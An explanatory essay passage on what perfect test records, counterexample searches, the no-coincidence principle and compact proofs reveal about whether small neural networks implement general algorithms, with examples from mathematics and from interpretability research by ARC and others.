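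They ran this method on a university computing cluster for graphs with 20 and 30 points, estimating the two probabilities for each graph from 4,000 random trials. They stopped after six runs of about two hours each because the results were so similar. The two probabilities came within 0.01 of each other, close to the sampling error, but the conjecture held at every stage.

This search had almost no chance of finding a counterexample, for two reasons. The graphs it tested were too small, and it could not have detected a counterexample in larger ones. Gladkov and colleagues later calculated that a version of their counterexample with only 82 points would work, but the two probabilities would differ by only about 10⁻⁴⁷. Detecting that difference would take roughly 10⁹⁴ random trials.

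Gladkov and colleagues found a counterexample by reasoning, after the search had failed. They built on the work of Hollom, who in 2024 had refuted a version of the conjecture in which one link can join three points, using ten points and six such links. They replaced each link with a strip of ordinary lines and 1,202 extra points that behaves in nearly the same way, so their counterexample has 10 + 6 × 1,202 = 7,222 points.

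### A short formula that nobody had found

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of space by formulas that use only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never folds or crushes space near any point. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that another polynomial map can always undo such a map.

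In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found a counterexample with the AI model Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reported. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) reports that the determinant is −2 everywhere, but that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. The paper also notes that the conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

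The formula is quick to check, but mathematicians had not found it in 87 years. Terence Tao explains why a brute-force search was unlikely to find it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. For a map of this degree, more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant must be zero, while each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The long failure to find a counterexample was therefore weak evidence that there was none.

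After the first counterexample, mathematicians found many more. Gallagher posted an infinite family a day later, and *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructed some in every higher dimension. The first counterexample was one of a group of related failures, as a network's errors often are.

### A search that had nothing to find

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one vertical line. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. People had checked more than 12 trillion zeros without finding an exception, according to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians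 verified the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

Before the proof, experts disagreed about how much evidence the checking provided. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) gave the hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true. Andrew Odlyzko, who had computed many of the zeros, would not have been especially surprised by a very large counterexample. He warned that the function settles into its long-run behaviour so slowly that even the zeros near the 10²⁰th do not represent what happens much higher.

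Some of the checks had better coverage than you would guess from a simple count. There were reasons to expect a counterexample near rare, unusually high peaks of the function, and Odlyzko searched where one was more likely. His searches included 175 million consecutive zeros far beyond the range of the complete checks.

The proof doesn't show that these searches were powerful, because even a weak search finds nothing when there is nothing to find. We can learn more about the power of mathematicians' searches from the false conjectures, where searches missed counterexamples for three different reasons. The search for exceptions to Pólya's conjecture had to go further, the bunkbed search needed a more precise checker and larger graphs, and the Jacobian search needed a better idea of where to look.

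### When is a perfect record surprising?

Some perfect records need no structural reason because chance predicts them. Freeman Dyson gave an example on Edge. He believed that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five, but that nobody can prove this. For instance, 131072 reversed is 270131, which is not a power of five.

The digits of large powers of two look random, and only one or two powers of five have any given number of digits. If we treat the digits as random, the expected number of exceptions with d digits is about 5 in 10ᵈ. Beyond 100 digits, the expected total is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰¹. Dyson's record can therefore go on forever without a reason, and only a remarkable coincidence would break it.

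A network can have a perfect record if its specification forbids only something it would hardly ever do anyway. For example, a small language model that almost never ranks "tree" as the most likely next word will probably pass a million random tests of a rule against doing so, however it works internally.

Addition is different, because only one of the 1,999 possible answers is right each time. A network that guessed at random would get all one million sums right with probability about 10^(−3,300,000), so a perfect record needs some explanation.

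An imperfect record needs an explanation too. The network with the ripple gap gets 995,500 sums right, and the probability of guessing that many is about 10⁻³'²⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The explanation is structural, since five of the network's six conditions for carrying are correct. If 1,000 random tests happened to miss the gap, we could conclude that the network was not guessing, but we would be wrong to conclude that it had a complete rule.

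Guessing is also the wrong comparison for inputs the network saw in training, because training on them is already a reason to expect correct answers.

### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

Gowers, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal, proposes that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He uses this principle to explain why mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π, although nobody has proved it. If 7s eventually became rarer, there would have to be a reason. Almost every reason he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits, and there is no sign of such a bias in 62.8 trillion digits.

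The Jacobian counterexample fits the principle well. Tao writes that, as first presented, it looked like a "massive miracle", but his post, two days after the announcement, could already explain most of it:

- Multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial. Three different inputs therefore give the same output, so no map can undo the multiplication.
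- Now require the linear polynomial to share no root with the quadratic, and fix their relative scale. After a small change to the inputs, we can still tell which root of the cubic belongs to the linear polynomial. Near any one input, the multiplication is therefore reversible.

A counterexample needs both properties. Restricting the multiplication to a suitable three-dimensional set gives Alpöge's map, apart from simple changes of variable. One piece of luck remains, because Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for why three free coordinates can describe that set.

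A coincidence can also have a reason other than the obvious one. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is not quite a whole number, though someone who calculated only its first twelve decimal places would naturally guess that it was. It comes so close because number theory gives a series for it that begins with 640320³ + 744, and all the remaining terms are tiny. The person who guessed would be right to look for a reason, but the reason isn't that the number is whole. Someone who concludes from a long run of correct sums that a network has a complete rule for carrying could be making the same mistake.

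Gowers finds his principle rather mysterious, and relies on the experience of mathematicians instead of trying to prove it. In *Opinion 90*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger describes the belief that every coincidence has a reason as unproved and unprovable, and says that most mathematicians take it for granted. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) uses Gowers's account to argue that the usual picture of mathematical practice is hard to reconcile with what complexity theory has proved about deduction.

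The principle is also difficult to apply to networks because Gowers restricts it to natural statements. He thinks a statement is less natural the more it depends on particular constants, and a claim about one trained network depends on thousands or billions of them. Experience with π and the primes may therefore be a poor guide to such a claim.

### A version for circuits

The Alignment Research Center, a research group that wants to explain the behaviour of neural networks, has tried to state the principle precisely for objects as arbitrary as a network. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* is about reversible circuits, which turn one string of bits into another of the same length and never send two inputs to the same output.

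A reversible circuit on 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. In other words, P means that a certain kind of counterexample does not exist.

For a typical circuit, P would be an outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of those inputs has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is therefore:

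(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 10, there are about a million such inputs. We would expect around 1,024 of them to be counterexamples, and the probability of finding none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits do have the property. A circuit that flips every bit turns the n zeros at the end into n ones, for example, and that is an obvious structural reason. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure of this sort that we can describe briefly. More precisely, it says that there is a fast checking program, V, which receives the circuit and an extra string called the advice:

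- If a circuit has property P, some reasonably short advice makes V accept it.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. For the circuit that flips every bit, the advice could be a description of what the circuit does. The advice doesn't have to be understandable to a person.

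An earlier version of the conjecture was trivial. It used circuits with a single output bit, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. V could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if the output was 1 every time. A circuit that always outputs 1 passes this test, and one that behaves like a random function almost certainly fails. Passing the test is a failed search for counterexamples, so such a search can separate the two kinds of circuit without identifying why the output is always 1. In the present version, a typical circuit has a counterexample at only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs, so a few random tests would miss them when n is large.

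The early version had a second fault. Many natural ways of building random circuits mostly produce circuits with a constant output, so it would not have been surprising for a circuit to output 1 every time. Random reversible circuits seem to avoid this problem.

### What the circuit conjecture would and would not show

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, instead of only 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the corresponding class for "no" answers. A counterexample is a short certificate that P is false. If NP = coNP, the absence of a counterexample would always have a short certificate too, which Gowers considers an extraordinary consequence.

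The actual conjecture is much weaker, because it allows V to make mistakes about circuits with some structure. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. It has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. Since V must accept every circuit that has P, the Alignment Research Center expects that pointing out the untouched bits would be enough to make V accept. But then V would also accept the other 63% of such circuits, which have counterexamples. So even if the conjecture is true, V's acceptance of a particular circuit would not establish the circuit analogue of claim B.

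Critics of the principle object that some truths have no reason shorter than the calculation that confirms them. If an arbitrary short program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no further explanation of why. Logicians have also proved that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs.

The first example is weak because a program has to do something, and stopping after 100 steps is not an outrageous coincidence. We would expect a one-in-a-hundred event to happen about ten times in 1,000 arbitrary programs. The conjecture concerns a property so improbable that, for large n, we would not expect any circuit of reasonable size to have it by chance. As for long proofs, a reason can be a convincing argument that falls short of a proof, and V only has to recognise that the property is plausible.

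The objection still has some force, since nobody has ruled out that some circuit has property P by sheer luck. The center doubts that anyone could, so it suspects that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the conjecture. Refuting it would be hard in any case, because the conjecture is true if NP = coNP. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, which implies P ≠ NP.

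The conjecture still appears to be open. When the center's researchers shared *A computational no-coincidence principle* on a discussion forum, they wrote that their research agenda partly depends on believing the conjecture, but that they had not worked on it directly for a while. They want to explain why a trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random network does. If the conjecture is false, they may lose faith that such explanations exist.

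The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines of code, also suggests that the reason a pattern holds may be long. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Someone may yet find a much shorter proof, but for now mathematicians know that the pattern never breaks and have no explanation they can follow.

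### Could the reason be many local rules?

Suppose we accept that a network's perfect record has a structural reason. It could still be something other than a general algorithm. One possibility is a stored table. Writing down the answers to all million sums takes about 11 million bits, and a network with 400,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 12.8 million, so it has enough room in principle. (A method called surprise accounting compares quantities of this kind.)

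More realistically, a network could learn a set of local rules that together cover the domain, as OthelloGPT's pattern detectors partly cover legal moves. For example, it could learn a separate rule for each of the 27 kinds of three-digit sum and never make a mistake.

The 27 rules could cover every pair without any coordination between them. The rarest kind of pair, in which the digits in each of the three columns add up to exactly 9, makes up 1,000 of the million pairs. A training set of 10,000 random pairs would therefore contain about ten examples of it, and more of every other kind. Training could correct each rule separately until all 27 were right.

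A perfect record favours a general algorithm over such a set of rules more strongly when training is less likely to get each rule right. If each of the 27 rules has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, there is only a 6% chance that all are right. A network with a general algorithm would always have a perfect record, so the record favours the general algorithm by about 17 to 1. If each rule has a 99.9% chance of being right, there is a 97% chance that all 27 are right, and the record hardly favours either explanation.

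As with a patched gap, a better test is to leave one kind of sum out of the training data. But a network that had learned a few broader rules, each covering several kinds of sum, could still get the missing kind right.

The four-colour theorem in mathematics says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. A proof from 1997 relies on a list of 633 configurations, which a computer checked one by one. It also includes a general argument that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. Without that argument, the proof would have only a large number of successful checks. Similarly, to explain a network's perfect record by its local rules, we also need to know why every input is covered by at least one of them.

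Separate rules become less plausible as the domain grows. There are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, kinds of sum for two 100-digit numbers, and no network could store a separate rule for each. To get them all right, a network would need rules that work together across any number of columns, which is close to what we mean by a general algorithm.

But nobody can test all those kinds of sum, so it is much harder to know that the record is perfect. Price and colleagues' adders had a record on long random problems that guessing would almost never produce, yet the structural explanation was only that they could handle short carries.

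## What does a compact proof add?

A perfect record doesn't show why a network is right. If somebody finds the reason in the parameters, they can sometimes use it to prove how often the network is right without running it on every input. The proof is compact if it takes far less work than running the network on every input.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small, single-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each one divides its attention among all four numbers, then scores the 64 possible answers according to the numbers it attended to. On average, the networks get 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists right and about 13,000 wrong. Claim B is false of a network like that, so the most anyone can prove is that its accuracy is high.

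### How the network finds the largest number

The mechanism has two steps. First, the network attends more to larger numbers. The number n gets about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, almost regardless of where the two are in the list. Second, each number raises its own score as the answer, in proportion to the attention it gets.

In the list 12, 61, 60, 35, the 61 gets about 77% of the attention and the 60 gets about 23%, so the model outputs 61. The split is closer in lists such as 60, 61, 60, 60, but 61 still gets 53%. The copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only in the 2,401 lists where all four numbers are that small.

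This account leaves out some small effects, such as the influence of a number's position on the attention it gets. When Gross and colleagues set that influence to zero, the average accuracy hardly changed. That experiment shows that position rarely matters, but a proof also has to cover the lists where it might. Their proof therefore assumes that each unexplained part takes whatever value would hurt the network most. If the network still answers correctly under that assumption, it will answer correctly whatever those parts actually do.

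### From 16.8 million lists to 87,000 combinations

Each proof consists of a computation and a mathematical argument. The computation takes a network's parameters and returns a number. The argument shows that, for any network with this design, the number is never higher than the network's accuracy. A mistaken account of the mechanism can therefore make the guaranteed accuracy too low, but never too high. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in the computation.

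To see how the account reduces the work, take a list whose largest number is 61 and whose last number is 20, and call the other two numbers a and b. Pick any wrong answer. Ignoring position, the lead of 61 over that answer is a weighted average with one term for each number in the list. Multiplying by the total weight doesn't change which answer wins, and it leaves a plain sum, S + A + B. Here S comes from 61 and 20, A from a, and B from b. This sum is the average of two others:

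S + A + B = ½(S + 2A) + ½(S + 2B)

The first bracket belongs to the list 61, a, a, 20 and the second to the list 61, b, b, 20. If the network picks 61 for both lists, it also picks 61 for the mixed list 61, a, b, 20. So if it is right on 61, 10, 10, 20 and on 61, 35, 35, 20, there is no need to run it on 61, 10, 35, 20. It is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, and Gross and colleagues account for position by assuming the worst order for each.

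They call this the cubic proof because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Shorter proofs avoid checking every combination by treating all sufficiently small third numbers as one group and assuming the worst case in that group. Some also replace the table of attention scores with its main pattern, which is about 600 times stronger than the next one.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 networks) |
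|---|---|---|
| Running every list | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than enumeration, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by a further 25 points.

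Much of the loss comes from combining worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately can guarantee only 0. The refinement in the table avoids some of this loss by moving the variation that two parts share into one of them before looking for the worst case.

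### Errors that add up

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. If Gross and colleagues simplify the product, the error is small. Simplifying each matrix separately would take less computation, and the errors would still be small in practice, but the worst-case combined error is orders of magnitude larger, which makes the guarantee useless.

Adding 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically gives a total of about 10, but the worst case is 100. A proof has to use the worst case unless it can show why the errors cancel. If this made the bound ten times too large at every layer, six layers would make it a million times too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel, because the errors have no structure. They call this the main obstacle to compact proofs.

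### Testing rival explanations

A proof can also test whether an explanation of a network is complete. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks whose task is to take two rearrangements of five cards and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

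Two earlier groups had explained such networks differently. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move the second card to the fourth place. Wu and colleagues found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together.

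In their own account, the network uses a small set of points, for example five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each rearrangement moves the points just as it moves the cards, and the network has at least one neuron for every pair of points. If this were exactly true, the score of a possible answer would depend only on how it differs from the right answer. The right answer would then have the same lead for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, and one run of the idealised network would check them all.

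The real network's scores differ from the idealised ones, so the proof also bounds how large the differences can be. If the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs that pass this test. For one network that Wu and colleagues show in detail, the proof from their account guarantees 100% accuracy, while a proof from the account with classes guarantees 0%.

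Wu and colleagues tried to prove the accuracy of 100 networks using their account of the mechanism. The proofs guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others, even though average accuracy was 100% when they ran the networks on every pair. They inspected the networks and found that 45 did not work as the account described, for instance because some pairs of points had no neuron. So networks with the same design, task and test results can differ in their mechanism, and the failed proofs helped identify those that did.

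A guarantee of 0% is still only weak evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or the proof built from it may be wasteful. In that respect a failed proof is like a failed search of unknown power. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for the explanation, because the proof would have failed if the real network were far from the idealised one. Experiments that switch off parts of a network can be a weaker test. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network for which the account with classes could not be true, and the results pointed the same way as before.

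The proof took 0.75 seconds per network and enumeration took 2.2 seconds. This difference is modest, but it would grow with the number of rearrangements.

### An error rate read from ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo* (2026) as a challenge. Its networks are even smaller, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

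One network has ten parameters, reads two numbers, x and then y, and has to identify which is smaller. If the numbers come from a standard bell curve, it is wrong on about one input in 13,000. A search with 1,000 random inputs would find no errors 93% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one would take about 39,000 inputs.

ARC wrote a perfect version by hand that subtracts the two numbers. After it reads both, one unit holds y − x if that is positive, and the other holds x − y if that is positive. Whichever unit is above zero determines the answer.

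The trained network does almost the same. Which of the two answers it gives depends on the sign of ax − by, where the positive numbers a and b depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions a and b may differ noticeably, but the sign is still correct. The other two regions contain the inputs where x and y are nearly equal, and there a and b agree to about one part in 2,048.

The network is therefore wrong only when the point (x, y) falls between the line x = y and the line ax = by. The angle between these lines is about ½ × 1/2,048 radians. There is one such sliver on each side of the origin, and a point from the bell curve is equally likely to lie in any direction, so:

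error rate ≈ (1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

A few steps of arithmetic replace tens of thousands of tests. They also show that counterexamples occur only when the two numbers differ by less than about one part in 2,000. Anyone who knows this can produce a counterexample almost immediately.

The next network ARC studied has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It has too many regions to examine one at a time, so ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to group them. Their estimate of its accuracy was about as efficient as random testing. They could also build a better version by hand, which was right 99.99% of the time.

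Researchers at ARC have not managed this for a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They can explain 5 of its 16 units. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another records how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others hold the maximum with one particular number left out, which is useful because this gives the second-largest number when the one left out is the largest. But most of the remaining 11 units have many connections to one another, and the approximations used in the explanation become less accurate as the units get more complicated. People outside ARC have since described more of the units, but an error rate would still have to be derived from those descriptions.

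### Surprise accounting

ARC uses a method called surprise accounting to decide whether an explanation is complete. Surprise is measured in bits, so an event with a probability of one in 2ᵏ counts as k bits. The total is the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on plus the surprise that remains about the network's performance once we accept the explanation.

For the ten-parameter network, the calculation is:

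- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten parameters and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for checking which of a and b is larger in each of the four easy regions
- 22 bits for finding that a and b agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the two hard regions

After that, almost nothing about the error rate is surprising, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC compares this with how strongly training had to select the parameters, also in bits. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Training probably had to make a and b nearly equal, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

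The same accounting can help distinguish a table from an algorithm. With no explanation, a perfect record on all one million sums is a coincidence of about 11 million bits. Describing the adding network as a table doesn't reduce this total, because each correct row is a separate coincidence. An explanation of how the network carries digits might need only a few hundred bits. If nobody can get the total far below 11 million, the network may be little better than a table.

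The total also limits how much checking an explanation can include. In a deep network, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. Checking every region would take more bits than the parameters contain, so ARC would not accept it as an explanation even if every check succeeded.

### Competing with random tests

Full understanding is a very high standard, and ARC now mostly aims for a lower one. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the conjecture that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as random tests could in the same time. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of parameters, and the estimate has to follow from the network's structure.

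Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's output averages 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Random testing would give an estimate of 1. An algorithm of the kind ARC wants would use 1 for those 100 inputs and keep its estimate of 0 for all the others, because it has found nothing that connects the tested inputs with the rest. Even if the network always outputs 1, the algorithm's estimate may not reach 1 until someone supplies the reason.

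Knowing the structure can let us estimate probabilities too small to measure with any feasible number of tests. If a disaster requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the disaster in random tests would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. The hard part is establishing that the events are independent.

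In May 2026, ARC reached its goal for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that passes summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also estimate, to within 30%, some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect.

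However, these networks had random parameters, so they had no task and therefore no gaps. Training creates relationships between units that the method's simple statistics leave out, and ARC has not yet extended the method to trained networks. A public contest also used random networks, which were 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep in the phase that ended in October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

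In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6, a large language model, will solve simple maths problems from an analysis of how the model works. The only way to find out is to run it and count. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but sees a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

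### Proofs about parts of larger networks

Another way to deal with large networks is to prove something about a small part of one, such as a circuit, which is a set of components and connections thought to produce a particular behaviour. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used a solver to check circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket. The first circuits came from a model with about 8,000 parameters, and each task had 128 possible inputs.

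Somani then turned to a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. For a circuit with three connections and a list of 1,280 prompts, he proved four claims:

- The circuit always chooses the same quotation mark as a simple reference program.
- Changes to irrelevant parts of the prompt don't affect the choice.
- Removing any one of the connections changes the choice for at least one prompt.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final internal state changes by up to 0.01.

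Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would establish the first claim. The last claim covers infinitely many internal states, so it needs a proof. None of the four claims applies to prompts outside those 1,280, and Somani gives one such prompt that the circuit gets wrong.

To make the proofs possible, he also had to remove a rescaling step from every layer of the model and replace part of the attention mechanism with a short program. His attempts to find a small circuit in the original mechanism had come close but failed. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. Another, selected using 512 prompts, got 255 of another 256 right. The only bracket circuit that got every new prompt right kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

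In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits in unmodified image classifiers. Their method tries removing components one at a time and leaves each one out only if a solver proves that the remaining circuit's scores stay close to the full network's for every image in a region around some given images. The usual method checks this only on a sample of images.

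For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the usual method found circuits of about 13 neurons in less than a second, but only 19% of them stayed close to the network throughout the region. The circuits with proofs had about 16 neurons, and each took about ten minutes to find. On three other sets of images, between 10% and 47% of the usual circuits stayed close. So a circuit that agreed with the network on a sample of images often disagreed with it on some images that were only very slightly different.

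These proofs show that a circuit agrees with its network, but not that either is right. If the network mislabels an image, a faithful circuit mislabels it too.

More than one circuit may agree with the same network. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy network that outputs its second input, x₂. One component computes x₂ directly. Two others compute x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂, which also combine to give x₂. The first component alone and the other two together are therefore both circuits that reproduce the whole network, and each stops doing so if any of its components is removed.

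Somani found something similar in the large model. When he switched off the two attention heads in his original quotation circuit, the model still chose correctly for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. It had another way to reach most of the same answers, so a proof about one circuit could not show that the model used a single procedure.

### Do proofs reach only tiny networks?

This objection is largely right for proofs about accuracy on a whole domain. The networks in both sets of accuracy proofs have one layer, and the transformers lack components that ordinary language models have. A network with 432 parameters is still too hard for ARC, while large language models have billions.

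But a large domain is less of an obstacle than a large network. If the transformers had to find the largest of ten numbers instead of four, testing every input would be infeasible. According to Gross and colleagues' formula, the cubic proof would need only about six times as much computation, although its guarantee might be weaker. Compact proofs are therefore most promising for a simple network with far too many inputs to test, such as one that adds 100-digit numbers.

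For larger networks, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones. The errors that ruin a proof would then mostly cancel, as they do in practice. But the result would be an estimate, and it could be wrong when a network has a hidden gap. The estimate treats the unexplained parts of the network as random noise, whereas a gap is a pattern that nobody has noticed. An investigator who overlooked the missing carry rule could get the adding network's accuracy almost right and still not know about the ripple gap. How far to trust the estimate would depend on how likely a search of the parameters was to find such a pattern if one existed.

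### Does a short proof show one algorithm?

These proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy, which directly supports only claim A. Establishing claim B requires a guarantee of 100%. The cubic proof's average guarantee of 95.31% allows a network to get almost 800,000 lists wrong. The adding network with the ripple gap gets 99.55% of sums right, so a proof that it gets at least 99% right could be valid despite the gap.

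The length of the proof provides some further evidence about claim C. To prove that a table with a million independent rows is entirely correct, we have to check every row, because any row we skipped could contain an error. If someone proves in far fewer than a million steps that the adding network is always right, the network can't be such a table and must treat many sums alike.

A network with a compact proof may still use more than one rule. Suppose it has a separate rule for each of the 27 kinds of three-digit sum. A proof could show that the network treats all sums of the same kind alike, then check one sum of each kind. This proof would be very short and would guarantee 100% accuracy. Claim C depends on how many separate cases the proof needs and whether one reason covers them all.

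The idealised shuffle network comes closest, because one case covers all 14,400 pairs. When the real network is close enough to it for the proof to guarantee 100%, we have good evidence for claim C as well as a proof of claim B. The ten-parameter network uses something very close to subtraction for every pair of numbers, but its slightly unequal coefficients cause rare errors. These errors make claim B false, though they look more like imprecise subtraction than a missing rule.
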